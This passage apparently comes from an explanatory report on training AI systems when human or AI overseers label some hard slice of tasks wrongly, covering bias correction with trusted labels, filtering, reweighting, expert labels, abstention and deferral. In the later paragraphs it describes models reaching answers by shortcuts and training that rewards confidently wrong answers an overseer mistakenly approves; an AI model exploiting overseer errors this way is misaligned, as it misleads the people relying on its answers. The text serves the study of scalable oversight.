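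Other work also favors quality over quantity once some good labels are available. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small, carefully labeled set barely improved the reward model, while adding checked comparisons kept improving it. *Labels or Preferences?* (Dong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of how to divide a budget between correct labels and cheaper comparisons of AI outputs.

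Trusted labels can also correct an estimate based on untrusted ones. Suppose reviewers report bugs in 50% of 10,000 programs. In a random sample of 100 of these programs, the reviewers reported bugs in 48, but trusted labels show bugs in 60. Adding the 12-point difference to the original 50% gives an estimate of 62% for the whole collection. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference, and several groups have adapted it to training.

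Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* that mixing a few good labels with many biased ones doesn't generally remove the bias. In one experiment, they flipped 40% of the preference labels for pairs of film reviews, then supplied correct labels for a fifth of the data. A model trained on the mixture wrote reviews that beat the original model's 83.9% of the time. Their correction for the bias raised this win rate to 93.3%, close to the 96.1% from training on correct labels alone.

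However, the flips were random, and random errors average out, so the experiment doesn't show that the method can correct the errors on a hard slice. Xia and colleagues' theory suggests that this would take many trusted labels, because the number needed for a given precision grows in proportion to how often the two kinds of label disagree. Reviewers are wrong on 70% of subtle questions and 11.5% of all questions, so the subtle questions would need about six times as many trusted labels as an average set of the same size.

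Frankel and colleagues work out how much untrusted labels can contribute at best. Let $B$ be the bias that the untrusted labels introduce into a training step, and let $S/n$ be the random error that remains after correcting them with $n$ trusted labels. With unlimited untrusted labels, the smallest possible average squared error is

$$\frac{B^2 \cdot S/n}{B^2 + S/n}$$

If the bias is small, this is close to $B^2$, and a few trusted labels add little. If the bias is large, it is close to $S/n$, so only more trusted labels can reduce it. On a hard slice, where the bias is large, a developer learns about as much as the trusted labels alone would provide. But $B$ is an average over all cases. If subtle questions are a tenth of the data, the average bias may look small, and the method will rely mostly on the untrusted labels, so the developer would have to correct that slice separately.

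### What to do with a known slice

Dropping suspect labels takes the least effort. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained a small network to predict from the weak supervisor's internal activations whether each of its answers was right, then kept only the highest-scoring answers. The chess supervisor was right on 6.9% of puzzles, but 95% of the answers they kept were right. The largest student trained on those answers reached 44.1% accuracy, compared with 39.9% for a student trained on the same number of correct answers to randomly chosen puzzles.

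The network mostly kept easier puzzles, so the student's success on hard ones depended on easy-to-hard generalization. The network also needed correct answers to train on and worked less well on questions in a different format. A network trained on ordinary code might not recognize the programs that mislead reviewers.

Reweighting keeps all the labels but gives some of them less influence. *REALM* (2026) learns one expertise score for each annotator, which can't represent a slice on which everyone is wrong. A developer could instead reduce the weight of all the untrusted labels in the slice, but would have to reduce it a great deal. Suppose 38 of 10,000 subtle questions have trusted labels with weight 1, and each of the other labels has weight $w$. A system that is always right matches the 38 trusted labels and 30% of the rest, while a system that is always wrong matches only the other 70%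 of the rest. The first scores higher only if $38 > 0.4 \times 9{,}962\,w$, so $w$ must be below about 0.01, which is so low that the developer might as well drop those labels.

If the slice is small, buying expert labels for all of it is the surest option. In the running example, 100 expert labels raise the number of correct labels from 885 to 955, while reversing the reviewers' verdicts raises it to 925. For 10,000 subtle questions, a developer would more likely buy a few hundred labels and rely on the model to generalize from them.

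The last option is to let the model abstain. Ren and colleagues instructed a model to avoid shortcuts and to decline when it couldn't give a valid derivation. On a set of hard mathematics problems, it went from never abstaining to abstaining 27.3% of the time. Wrong answers fell by 14 percentage points, right answers reached by a shortcut fell by about 7, and right answers with sound reasoning fell by 6 (from 41.2% to 35.2%). Losing some sound answers is worthwhile where mistakes do serious harm, but the model still answered 35% of the problems wrong.

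Training a model to abstain is harder if the ordinary overseer supplies the rewards. Suppose an answer earns 1 point if the overseer approves it and loses 1 point if not, while abstaining earns 0. If the overseer approves 70% of wrong answers on some slice of tasks, a wrong answer there earns 0.4 points on average, so training favors it over abstaining. Developers therefore need trusted labels to reward abstention correctly. Otherwise, they can train the model to abstain on the whole slice, losing any right answers it might have given.

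The system can defer to an expert instead of leaving the question unanswered. In the code-review example, an expert would have to review one question in ten for as long as the system is in use. If the system defers only when it's unsure, experts will review fewer questions, but the system will keep giving the wrong answers it is confident about. The experts' verdicts would also be new trusted labels, which the developer could use to notice when the slice changes.
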